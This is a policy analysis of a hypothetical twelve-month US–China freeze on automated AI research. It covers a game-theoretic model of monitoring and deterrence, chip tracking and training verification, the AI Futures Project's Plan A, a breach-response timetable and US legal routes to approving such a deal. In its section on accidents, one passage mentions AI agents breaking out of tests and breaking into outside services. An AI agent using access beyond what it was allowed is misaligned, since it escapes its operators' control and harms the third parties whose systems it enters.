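He sets the value of surviving at 1 and the value of sole control over the most advanced AI at 4. If both countries freeze or both race, each expects half of that control, worth 2. Developing AI costs 0.8, and waiting costs 0.2. A country's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value it would then have, minus its costs.

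| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries freeze | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does. If the rival freezes, advancing yields 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if the rival advances, it yields 1.0 instead of 0.6. So both race and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 from freezing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If both froze, each would get 1.5 more than from racing, with 0.9 coming from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs.

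Monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat. If one country catches the other cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets the racing payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. Once the chance of detection reaches about 32 percent, the expected payoff from cheating is no better than the 2.5 from complying.

How much monitoring this takes depends on the response window, the time a country has to detect a breakout and answer it before losing its position. Gan measures monitoring as the average number of findings per month that it would produce if the other side were cheating. His deterrence condition is

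monitoring ≥ temptation ÷ response window.

The temptation to cheat is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0), or 0.383. With a window of 12 months, the countries must detect a breakout at a rate of at least 0.0319 a month. At that minimum rate, a breakout would go unnoticed for 31 months on average.

Both governments must also be willing to bear the cost of monitoring. Under Gan's participation condition, that cost must not exceed what either country gains from cooperating. He sets it at 27 per unit of monitoring, so a gain of 1.5 covers at most 0.0556 findings a month (1.5 ÷ 27).

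A freeze can hold only if both conditions are met, which requires a response window of at least 6.89 months (0.383 ÷ 0.0556), called the critical window. With a shorter window, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating outweighs the benefit of the freeze.

This is a low standard of safety, since a breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time at the deterrence threshold. That is acceptable in the model because a rational rival wouldn't try, but a president might well want better odds. With Gan's costs, the most monitoring the countries would pay for on the first day gives a 49 percent chance of catching a breakout in time, so there would be no deal if either government insisted on 50 percent.

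### Why a freeze gets harder to keep

The response window depends on catch-up time, the months a trailing party needs to reach a leader that has stopped. Gan's follower needs 12 months to close a six-month lag because it makes most of its progress by copying. At the start, 81 percent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. If its own research advances at a constant speed *a*, and copying closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month, catch-up time is

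(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*).

During a freeze the gap between the two countries stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later makes faster progress. The time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two. After 18.9 months it drops below 6.89 months, the point at which the two countries would no longer agree to pay for enough monitoring. Plan A's pause would have to last five years, more than three times as long.

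The value of the freeze falls gradually until it reaches the limit. At the start, the freeze is worth 1.638 to each country after subtracting the cost of the least monitoring that deters cheating. This falls to 1.044 by month 18, barely above the 1.0 from racing, and to 0.699 by month 24. Monitoring could still deter cheating at month 24, but neither country would pay for it because racing would be worth more.

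An inspection rule that was good enough when the governments signed can later become too slow. Suppose inspectors need ten months to detect a secret programme. If it began on the first day of the freeze, they would detect it before it overtook the leader. But a programme that began a year later would need only 8.61 months to overtake the leader, so they would detect it too late.

### What moves the date

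The table gives the last month in which the freeze can hold when one of Gan's assumptions changes. Each figure is for a freeze planned to last 36 months.

| Assumption | Last month |
|---|---|
| Main case | 18.9 |
| One month to restart after detecting a breakout | 14.8 |
| Two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
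| Follower makes 41 percent of its initial progress by copying, not 81 percent | 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind has equal computing power and copies nothing | Never holds |
| Both countries verify that they do equal safety research | 25.5 |

Each month spent deciding how to respond shortens the window by a month. In the main case, a delay of more than about five months rules out the deal from the start. A company with idle chips could resume training within days, so most of the delay would be political. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The North Korean deal offers some support for this, since the CIA had suspected secret enrichment for several years before American officials confronted North Korea about it.

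The cost of monitoring matters even more. Gan counts only resources such as inspectors and equipment, and acknowledges that his model omits the security risk described by Coe and Vaynman. If governments also count the secrets that monitoring exposes, his cost figure of 27 is too low, and at twice that figure the freeze can't begin.

Intrusive inspection could also help the follower copy the leader. Gan calculates that cutting the rate of copying by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months to catch-up time, so leaks that raised the rate by 10 percent would shorten catch-up time by a similar amount.

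Near-equal rivals have less time. A follower that was six months behind, had as much computing power as the leader and relied only on its own research would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main case. Halving the cost of monitoring would make a deal possible, but Gan's formula implies that the deal would hold for only about five months.

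Between countries of equal ability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. Whether a freeze can hold, and for how long, then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is decisive, no deal can hold. If the lead must be nine months, a freeze can hold until month 5.7, and if it must be 12 months, until month 12.4.

Verified safety research, by contrast, makes the freeze more valuable. Gan normally assumes that the follower's safety research goes half as fast as the leader's. If an agreement made the two speeds equal, a 36-month freeze would leave a 1.6 percent chance of catastrophe in his simulation, down from 2.3 percent. He applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the payoff table. The payoff from cooperation is then 2.6, the critical window shrinks to 5.44 months, and the freeze can hold until month 25.5.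 The benefit depends on inspectors being able to tell safety research from capability research, because a company could relabel capability work as safety work.

The expected split of control also matters. If the leader expected 55 percent of control instead of half, the last month would fall to 10.8, because the follower would gain less from freezing and be more tempted to cheat. At 60 percent it would fall to 2.9. In this model the follower is the one reluctant to freeze, because a freeze preserves its weaker position.

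Trump's remarks imply the opposite, because he expects a race to increase the American lead. Suppose Washington expected to win 90 percent of control by racing and only half under a freeze. With the other values unchanged, racing would be worth 1.96 to it, and the gain from a freeze, before monitoring, would shrink from 1.5 to 0.54. Even on the first day, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout would take away 0.86, more than the whole gain, so Washington would reject the deal. Whether both governments gain therefore depends heavily on how confident the leading government is of winning.

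### How the size of the danger changes the answer

The risks in the payoff table are lower than those in the AI Futures Project scenario that supplies many of Gan's other numbers. In his simulation of that scenario, racing carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month freeze with safety research cuts this to 27 percent, a 24-month freeze to 7 percent and a 36-month freeze to 2.3 percent.

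These figures are based on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends when one of them builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, perhaps because that country can then restrain the other. If both countries continue until they have built such systems, the risk after a 24-month freeze is 79 percent instead of 7 percent, because the follower still has to go through the most dangerous stage, with less safety knowledge than the leader. A government should expect much less from a freeze if it doubts that the first country to finish would make the world safe.

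A higher risk of catastrophe weakens the threat that enforces a deal, even though it might seem to make a deal easier. The threat to race is credible only if a country that catches a cheater would rather race than wait. If a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather wait even after catching the follower cheating. The follower can then cheat without fearing a response, and no amount of monitoring will deter it.

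Safety research during the freeze makes a race more survivable, which makes the threat credible again. In this version, Gan finds that the deal works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The governments would have to get through the first six months without an effective threat.

He also tests a scenario in which unrestrained development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and a race carries a 28 percent chance. The threat to restart is credible from the beginning, but a freeze prevents less harm, so the countries are willing to pay less to monitor it. The deal lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. A freeze is easiest to sustain when governments fear a race enough to pay for monitoring, but not so much that they would refuse to race in response to cheating.

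### Where the model is weakest

Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the result is sensitive to them. If each government valued sole control at 6 instead of 4, his formulas would give a critical window of about 8.6 months, and the freeze could hold only until about month 12.

Many of the other inputs come from a single worked example by the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months for full-speed AI development to surpass human scientists, the follower's lag and the follower's 12-month catch-up time. The project presents these inputs as judgements. Gan infers the importance of copying from them, and no one has measured it.

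Doubling the guess of 18 months to 36 moves the last month only from 18.9 to 19.1. The growth of computing power has a much larger effect, and the model assumes a freeze wouldn't change it. In practice, companies that couldn't train larger models might buy fewer chips, which would give the governments more time. An agreement could also limit new chips directly.

The meaning of "decisive" is more debatable. In the model, a country loses its position when its rival passes the frozen frontier, even if the rival's lead is temporary. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. But the follower then has nobody to copy and must rely on its own research, which advances at about 13 percent of the leader's pace. After restarting, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6.

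If only that final milestone matters, the follower's breakout achieves little, and the shrinking window is no reason to end the freeze. Gan's definition makes sense if a country can use a temporary lead before either side reaches that milestone. Cyberattacks are the most plausible example, since OpenAI already classes one model as able to attack well-defended targets. It is much less clear whether a few months' advantage in such attacks would change the balance between two nuclear powers.

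In both Gan's model and Coe and Vaynman's, a report of cheating is always true. But evidence about AI research would often be ambiguous, and a mistaken accusation could lead a country to restart even though its rival had complied. More monitoring might therefore cause more false alarms as well as deter more cheating.

Even if both conditions are met, the governments could still race if they don't expect each other to comply. The model also covers only one round of decisions at a time. Governments that expected to renew the freeze would have more to lose by cheating, so the freeze could be more stable than these numbers imply.

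### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead range from a few months to two years. The AI Futures Project's example uses a lag of four to eight months between a leader and its follower, and Gan uses six months, based on that example. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months. According to CBS News, Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years. He gave no basis for the figure, and because he opposes slowing down, he has reasons both to claim a large lead and to believe in one.

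These estimates concern AI in general, but the hypothetical deal covers only the ability to do AI research. They also measure how far China lags behind the US, not how long it would take to catch up. To work that out, negotiators would also need to know how much Chinese progress depends on American ideas and how much computing power Chinese companies can use.

If Chinese developers mostly learn from American work, which they could keep doing during a freeze, Finke's seven months is close to Gan's main case, in which a freeze can hold until about month 19. If they would make the same progress on their own, it is closer to Gan's near-equal cases.

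The next table applies his formula for a follower that copies nothing. It uses the main case's monitoring cost and assumes that the leader can restart immediately.

| Chinese lag | Equal computing power | Half the American computing power | A quarter of the American computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (Finke) | Never holds | Never holds | Until month 5 |
| 12 months (Trump's lower figure) | Less than one month | Until month 6 | Until month 12 |
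| 18 months (Trump's higher figure) | Until month 5 | Until month 11 | Until month 17 |

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so the column for equal computing power is the least likely to apply. If China has a quarter of American computing power, the length of cooperation differs by a year between Finke's estimate of the lead and Trump's higher one. If Trump is right about the lead, the United States has more time to detect and respond to a Chinese breakout than in most of these cases. His estimate is a better argument for a monitored freeze than against one, unless he is also right that racing would make the lead permanent.

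Beijing has to judge the opposite risk, that the United States will advance in secret. The United States would start ahead of China, and nobody has a good estimate of how long a secret advance would take to become decisive. Gan assumes 12 months in his main case. If that time also shrinks as computing power grows, it becomes the tighter limit on the freeze, and the last month in which both governments gain falls from 18.9 to 12.4. A freeze that suits Washington may therefore be too long for Beijing.

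### The length of the invented freeze

The month 18.9 figure comes from a 36-month freeze, in which a cheater has plenty of time to overtake the other side before that side is due to restart, so it shouldn't be read as the ideal length. A shorter freeze gives both sides protection that doesn't depend on inspectors.

In Gan's main case, a follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to catch up. One that starts in month six needs another 10.25 months, until after month 16. If the freeze ends after 12 months, the leader restarts before the follower can overtake it, even if nobody has noticed the cheating. The follower has similar protection if a secret American advance takes 12 months to become decisive. During the freeze, a cheating follower could still narrow the gap, and a cheating leader could widen it.

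An 18-month freeze lacks this protection. With the same numbers, a follower that began cheating in roughly the first eight months could overtake the leader before the freeze ended, so the leader would have to detect the cheating and respond. In the version that uses the scenario's own risks, the leader's threat to respond isn't credible for the first 6.1 months, which is most of the period in which cheating could succeed.

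In this example, the United States and China freeze automated AI research for 12 months. The length is an illustration, not a real proposal. The freeze starts once both governments have trained the small reference model and agreed on how much compute that took, so that neither uses up part of the year arguing about measurement.

At this length, only one of the automatic cuts takes effect before the last day. The cap on new models falls from 10²⁶ to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after six months, and companies avoid the much tighter limits of a longer deal. By Fearon's reasoning, a short deal should also make the two governments less stubborn about the details.

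The 12 months are safer in some cases than in others. A Chinese programme seven months behind, with a quarter of American computing power and nothing to copy, could catch up in about nine months, and one with equal computing power could do so sooner. The governments would then have to rely on detection. A year is also a short time to negotiate a successor agreement. Negotiators took about 20 months to get from the Iranian interim deal to a final agreement, so American and Chinese negotiators would need to start in the first weeks.

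## Checking compliance and answering a suspected breach

A twelve-month freeze would end before engineers finished some of the tools that researchers propose for checking it. The United States and China would have to start with methods they could use within a few months and develop the others for a successor agreement.

### What inspectors could use within months

Each government could begin by listing its large data centres and the AI chips in them. Inspectors could check the list against sales records, because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. If a manufacturer's records show 50,000 chips going to a company that declares 40,000, inspectors can ask the company about the other 10,000.

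The records no longer show where chips are once someone secretly resells them. The Center for a New American Security working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites evidence from six news outlets that smugglers moved tens to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order from China for servers containing 2,400 H100s.

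Satellite images can reveal undeclared data centres. A large one needs cooling equipment, a substation and a year or more of construction, and its power use appears in local grid records. But images and grid records only indicate how much computing a site could do. A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one running a model for customers. A government could also hide its chips underground or in an old factory, or put them next to a power station so that the electricity never crosses the public grid.

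People working on a secret project know its purpose, which photographs can't show. Inspectors can interview engineers separately and compare their answers, and a deal can protect and reward whistleblowers. But it can take a long time for someone to come forward. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme in breach of the 1972 convention banning such weapons, and Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of the programme's scientists, defected in 1989. An American AI company would struggle to keep a secret that long, since its staff talk to journalists and move to competitors. A Chinese state project could choose its staff carefully and watch them, so Washington would probably learn less from whistleblowers than Beijing would.

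### Tools that still need development

None of these methods proves what a chip has computed. To show that, a developer would save regular snapshots of a model during training, along with the data and code used. It would give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each snapshot, a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the contents but no longer matches if anyone alters them. The inspectors would later pick a few intervals between snapshots at random. For each one, a computer that both governments trust would repeat the training from the first snapshot and check whether it produces the next.

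Nobody has yet built a computer for this purpose that both the US and Chinese governments would trust. Chips also give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the test must allow small differences, which a cheat could try to exploit. Even a perfect test would miss undeclared chips and could not show whether a person or an AI system had designed the experiment.

Tamper-evident hardware is meant to stop an owner from feeding false readings to a monitor. The monitor sits in a sealed case and signs its reports with a secret key, which it erases if anyone opens the case. It would have to withstand a state's engineers with months of physical access. Each side would also suspect the other's devices. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied installing any. The two governments could reduce the suspicion by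 building the monitors together and each taking apart a random sample.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that monitoring technology for data centres would take one to two years to prepare. Its author, Scott Alexander, contributed to the plan, so the estimate may be optimistic.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, combines most of these methods in a 90-page scenario called Plan A. The project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises the scenario's timetable. The scenario measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same amount.

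| Year | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Owners declare their chips, new training stops, and most of the world joins a "Consortium" |
| 2030 | AI research restarts, in public and at a controlled speed |
| 2032 | The American economy grows by about 50 percent in a year |
| 2034 | The world has 60 billion H100-equivalents, and the two sides can destroy each other's new data centres |
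| 2035 | AI matches top human experts in every field, and the Consortium pauses it there |
| 2040 | Careful progress towards superintelligence resumes |

The first year closely resembles a partial interim agreement. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (worth about $100 million) declare them first. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Analysts from many countries compare the lists of purchases and sales, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites.

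Investigators cannot trace about 1 percent of the computing power sold. Satellite images later help them find half of that, and the governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who hands in the rest. Alexander puts the tracking rate slightly lower, at 98.5 percent of existing chips.

All new training stops during that first year, though companies may keep running their existing models. Each side installs devices in the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training. A summary the AI Futures Project added in September describes the pause as temporary, to last while engineers develop better verification.

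The chips then move to licensed data centres, which Alexander calls "whitesites". Auditors from the other side can inspect them, and auditors at the chip factories make sure that new chips go there too. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost several billion dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

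When research restarts, developers have to publish how they design and train their models, while customers' use of AI stays private. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that publication should speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and make the deal easier to enforce. It also eases the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors can't steal methods that developers have already published. The drawback is that the leading country gives its methods away, which is much easier for Beijing to accept than for Washington.

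The last part of Plan A covers what happens if the deal collapses. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that countries that resumed racing after a slowdown might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. The plan therefore tries to ensure that the new data centres would not outlast the deal. The United States builds its own in Mongolia, and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal fails, the United States and Canada move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys them rather than lose them. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them encrypted permission.

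According to Hamamoto, five of Plan A's authors put the chance that governments will carry out something like it at between 3 and 15 percent. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments do.

### Objections to Plan A

The growth in computing power has drawn the most detailed criticism. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the new data centres to flammable buildings built beside a fire. Computing power in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, or less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

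According to a reply under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, the growth is deliberate. The plan gets its progress from chips and holds algorithms back because new algorithms spread to secret projects and large numbers of chips don't. The post itself is open to a version that mainly limits chips, which would also be easier to enforce.

Forethought doubts that the threat to destroy a violator's data centres would work. The victim of a breach would have to detect it and destroy the data centres within days, and be willing to do so. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but here it would deter the victim from carrying out the threat, because the victim would lose its own data centres and most of its factories and robots in return. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the sites without human approval.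 This would avoid the hesitation, but people would lose their last chance to notice a false alarm.

Other critics think Plan A monitors the wrong thing. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers who publish freely will probably discover a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, which counting data centres would not detect. He wanted criminal penalties for spreading such ideas. The project's side answered that the plan already slows work on algorithms, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, as the critic proposed, both governments would learn of an efficient method and either could use it in secret.

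A shorter deal avoids part of the first objection, because fewer chips pile up in a year than in ten. But *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that pausing without reducing the danger can still use up a country's lead and leave more chips for the race that follows. Its author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

### How much computing power could stay hidden

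In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips totalled more than 15 million H100-equivalents, doubling about every seven months. At that rate the total would have reached about 45 million by late November. The table uses 1 percent, the share of chips that Plan A's investigators cannot trace at first. For comparison, a one-gigawatt data centre, about the size of the largest today, holds roughly a million H100-equivalents if its owner fills it with recent Nvidia chips.

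| World total, in H100-equivalents | Untracked 1 percent | Compared with a one-gigawatt cluster | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million (Epoch AI's estimate) | 150,000 | 15 percent | 19 days |
| 45 million (projected to November 2026) | 450,000 | 45 percent | 6 days |
| 280 million (implied by Plan A's figures for 2029) | 2.8 million | Nearly three times as large | 1 day |

The last column assumes that an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a training run uses 40 percent of that. Even in the first row, a secret project could reach the invented deal's cap on new models in under three weeks. In a year it could perform about 19 times as many operations as the cap allows, or use the chips to run existing models as automated researchers. Tracking 99 percent of chips therefore wouldn't prevent a determined government from exceeding the cap. The problem also grows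 every year, because the same untracked share contains more chips as the total rises.

The project would still be slow by the standards of the leading companies. With 150,000 H100-equivalents, it would need a year to do what a one-gigawatt cluster does in less than two months. If the chips were H100s, it would need about 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. It would also have to bring the chips together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run spread across separate places reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. Chips scattered among dozens of smugglers' customers would be much less useful for training than the same number in one place.

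The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent interval) without giving the US government unambiguous evidence of it. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. Alexander reports that the team calculated such a project would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

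The decade offers little reassurance about the hypothetical freeze, because in Plan A the open projects resume work in 2030 and stay ahead of the secret one, whereas under a freeze they stand still. The AI Futures Project also concedes, in discussing further research, that secret projects are "much more worrying" if a deal starts once AI has largely automated programming, which is about when a freeze on automated AI research would start.

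### From a suspicion to a response

Most suspicions will begin with ambiguous evidence, such as a missing shipment of chips or an unexplained rise in power use. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to deal with such questions under the launcher freeze and the ABM Treaty. Each government appointed a commissioner, and the two delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year. They kept their discussions private so that either side could explain or correct its conduct without public humiliation.

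In 1973 American satellites photographed new Soviet silos that would have broken the launcher freeze if they had been for missiles. Soviet officials told the commission that the silos were launch-control posts, and American intelligence eventually agreed. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it was late in dismantling several dozen old launchers. It promised to send no more new missile submarines on sea trials until it had finished. It kept that promise and finished within months.

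The commission did much worse when one side denied a violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the breach only in 1989. The United States could keep arguing for six years because the radar was still unfinished, but nobody could wait that long to settle a dispute over a training run that takes 19 days.

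An AI commission could keep the privacy of the original but would need strict deadlines. A government that suspected a breach would first ask about it privately. It would not have to reveal what made it suspicious, but it should be able to demand that the operator keep all records and leave the chips where they are. Otherwise, anyone who was cheating would be warned by the question and could switch the chips to innocent work within hours.

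An inspection would follow within days. The commission would then report what the inspectors found and where the two governments disagree. Each government has one vote, so neither can outvote the other. The complaining government must therefore be free to respond once the deadline passes, whether or not the two agree.

The response should match what the other side has gained. If a company has exceeded the cap by 10²⁵ FLOP, its rival's government could allow its own companies the same amount of extra training. That removes most of the benefit of cheating and leaves the rest of the freeze in place. A full restart is the last step, if the other government refuses inspection or turns out to be running a secret programme. The country restarting should say publicly what would make it stop again, because otherwise the other side has no reason to return to the agreement.

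### Accidents, rogue companies and governments

The same breach can have different causes. A company might miscount its training compute. An AI agent might break out of a test and use someone else's chips, much as OpenAI's agents broke into outside services in July. A company might hide a training run from its own government to get ahead of its competitors, or a government might order a training run that breaks the agreement.

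Evidence from the site may not show whether the company or the government is responsible, since a state could use a company as cover. The government's response when the other side privately asks about the suspected breach is more informative. If the government stops the work, lets inspectors in and prosecutes the managers, the other side can reasonably treat the breach as the company's. If it delays access or the records disappear, the other side should treat the breach as the government's own, even if a private firm owns the chips.

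Punishing the company doesn't undo its gain, because the forbidden model still exists in a country that could use it. The government could put the known copies under joint seal, but others might remain. The right to match the extra training should therefore apply even to a rogue company's breach. For a small accident that a company reports itself, a correction and a tighter count would be enough, because a harsher response would discourage companies from reporting.

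### Countries outside the deal

A country that hasn't signed could overtake the two that have, although MIRI expects this to take a couple of years. In a twelve-month freeze, the more immediate risk is that American or Chinese companies move forbidden work abroad. The limits would have to apply to a company wherever it operates, including on chips it rents in other countries. Inspectors would then need permission from the countries that host the data centres.

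Plan A offers other countries data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. It gives the United States 35 percent of computing power, China 20 percent and the rest of the world 45 percent. Forethought objects that if Europe caught up, some of its data centres would be within China's military reach instead of America's, and the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

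A one-year deal doesn't need anything so elaborate. The United States and China strongly influence the few factories that make AI chips, so they could place restrictions on large sales to countries that won't declare where the chips go. Other governments might resent two powers rationing a technology that both keep using. They would have more reason to help if the two powers shared the inspectors' findings with them and let them buy chips for ordinary commercial use.

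### How the invented deal checks compliance

These checks, like the rest of the example, are the author's illustration and not a real proposal.

- Before the freeze starts, each government declares every site with more than 2,800 H100-equivalents, including those its companies rent abroad, and hands over five years of chip sales records.
- Each side may make twelve visits at short notice during the year. Inspectors count chips, read power meters and check cables, but may not copy code or model files.
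- Data centres that open during the freeze have only slow connections between chips, to make large training runs impractical there.
- Every day, each company sends a joint commission a fingerprint of its signed experiment plans and results. The other government picks 20 experiments a month, and an auditor from the company's home country examines the originals and interviews the researchers who signed them.
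- Employees may report directly to the commission, and both governments promise not to punish them.
- If a country outside the deal trains a model above the cap, the two governments meet within two weeks to decide whether to adjust their own limits.

The fingerprints stop a company from rewriting its records later, but a record can be false from the start, which is why there are also interviews. A researcher who signed a plan without reading it would have trouble explaining why the experiment was worth doing.

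After a suspicion, the clock runs as follows:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | One government asks a private question, and the operator must preserve its records and leave its chips in place |
| 3 | The other government answers in writing |
| 7 | Inspectors may visit the site, without using up one of the twelve visits |
| 21 | The commission reports the facts and any disagreement to both governments |
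| 30 | The complaining government may match the suspected gain |
| 45 | It may restart fully if the other side has blocked inspection or run a secret state programme |

The limit is 45 days because, in Gan's model, a government that needs two months to restart can't sustain a freeze for a full year. The timetable is still too slow to interrupt a 19-day training run that nobody suspects until it is half finished, but it gives the other side a chance to respond before the cheat has used the new model for research for many months.

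## Legal routes to domestic approval

The hypothetical deal would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres and forbid training runs that are legal today. An American president can promise Xi Jinping both without having the power to make private companies comply. How binding the promise is depends on which of four legal routes the US government uses to approve it, and on how the Chinese government binds its own firms.

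### The four American routes

In American usage, a treaty is an international agreement approved by two-thirds of the senators present, which means 67 if all 100 vote. The president then ratifies it, formally accepting it as binding on the country. An executive agreement is just as binding in international law but doesn't need the two-thirds vote. Congress can authorise one by passing an ordinary law through both houses, or the president can make one under the president's own constitutional powers. Governments can also make a political commitment, a public promise to each other that has no legal force.

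Presidents seldom use the treaty route. *International Law and Agreements*, a Congressional Research Service report (Mulligan 2023), cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of American international agreements are executive agreements. *Samsons or Methuselahs* mentions a fall in treaty approvals and the failed attempts to join conventions on disability and the law of the sea. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the disability convention, five votes short of two-thirds. But the 90 percent includes many routine agreements, such as those on postal arrangements and food aid. Presidents have usually gone to the Senate on subjects such as arms control, so the overall figure is a poor guide to what would happen to an AI freeze.

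| Route | Votes needed | Time after signing | Power over AI companies | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | Seven weeks for the 1963 test ban, over eight months for New START in 2010; some never pass | Partial; criminal penalties need a separate law | By giving notice, in practice without asking Congress |
| Executive agreement approved by both houses | A majority in each, though ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes | Four months for SALT I, about a year for the North American trade agreement of 1992 | Full, if the law includes rules for companies | Alone, unless the law restricts it |
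| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None | Can take effect the same day | Only what existing laws allow | Alone |
| Political commitment | None | Can take effect the same day | Only what existing laws allow | At any time, without breaking the law |

A treaty alone may not be enough to bind American companies. American courts can apply some treaty provisions directly, but lower courts have found that provisions that create crimes or spend public money need a separate act of Congress. A freeze would probably need both criminal penalties and money for inspections, so its supporters would have to win two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty and then a majority in both houses to pass the law.

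The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opens private chemical plants to international inspectors, shows how long domestic approval can take. The United States signed it in January 1993, and the Senate approved it in April 1997. Congress did not pass the law applying the treaty to private companies and individuals until October 1998.

A president who makes an agreement without Congress has weaker legal authority. The Supreme Court has accepted such agreements mainly for settling financial claims with foreign governments. When one conflicts with a federal law on a subject that belongs to Congress, courts have followed the law, as Mulligan explains. The regulation of business is such a subject. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing private steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not given him the power.

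A political commitment doesn't need a vote in Congress, but it can still face some scrutiny there. Since September 2023, the secretary of state has had to send Congress the text of significant non-binding deals every month, and officials have had to put oral agreements in writing. Deals that rest on the legal powers of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are exempt, so the administration might not have to report the Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

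### Whether an AI model is an armament

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 could stop a president acting alone from agreeing to a freeze. Its rule at 22 U.S.C. § 2573 forbids action under that act "or any other Act" that would oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". It exempts treaties and limits that Congress has authorised with further legislation.

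The act does not define "armaments". A model that designs experiments isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, and it usually belongs to a private company, while the rule concerns the armaments "of the United States". A nearby section of the U.S. Code lists "technology with potential military application" separately from armaments, which suggests that Congress saw a difference between them. But this inference is weak, because the item that lists such technology also mentions weapons systems, which are plainly armaments.

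The rule is more likely to cover a freeze that applies to the Pentagon's own laboratories, and China would hardly accept one that exempted them. Caps that stopped the armed forces from training a model to break into enemy networks would limit something much like a weapon. A year's halt could also be militarily significant if, as Gan's model assumes, a temporary lead in AI can be decisive.

A president who used only constitutional powers could still argue that the rule doesn't apply, because it covers action under "any other Act", and "Act" normally means a statute. Congress changed the wording from "any other law" in 1994. No court appears to have settled the point, and one may never do so, because people who challenge executive agreements often can't show they have the right to sue. A political commitment falls outside the rule because it creates no legal obligation.

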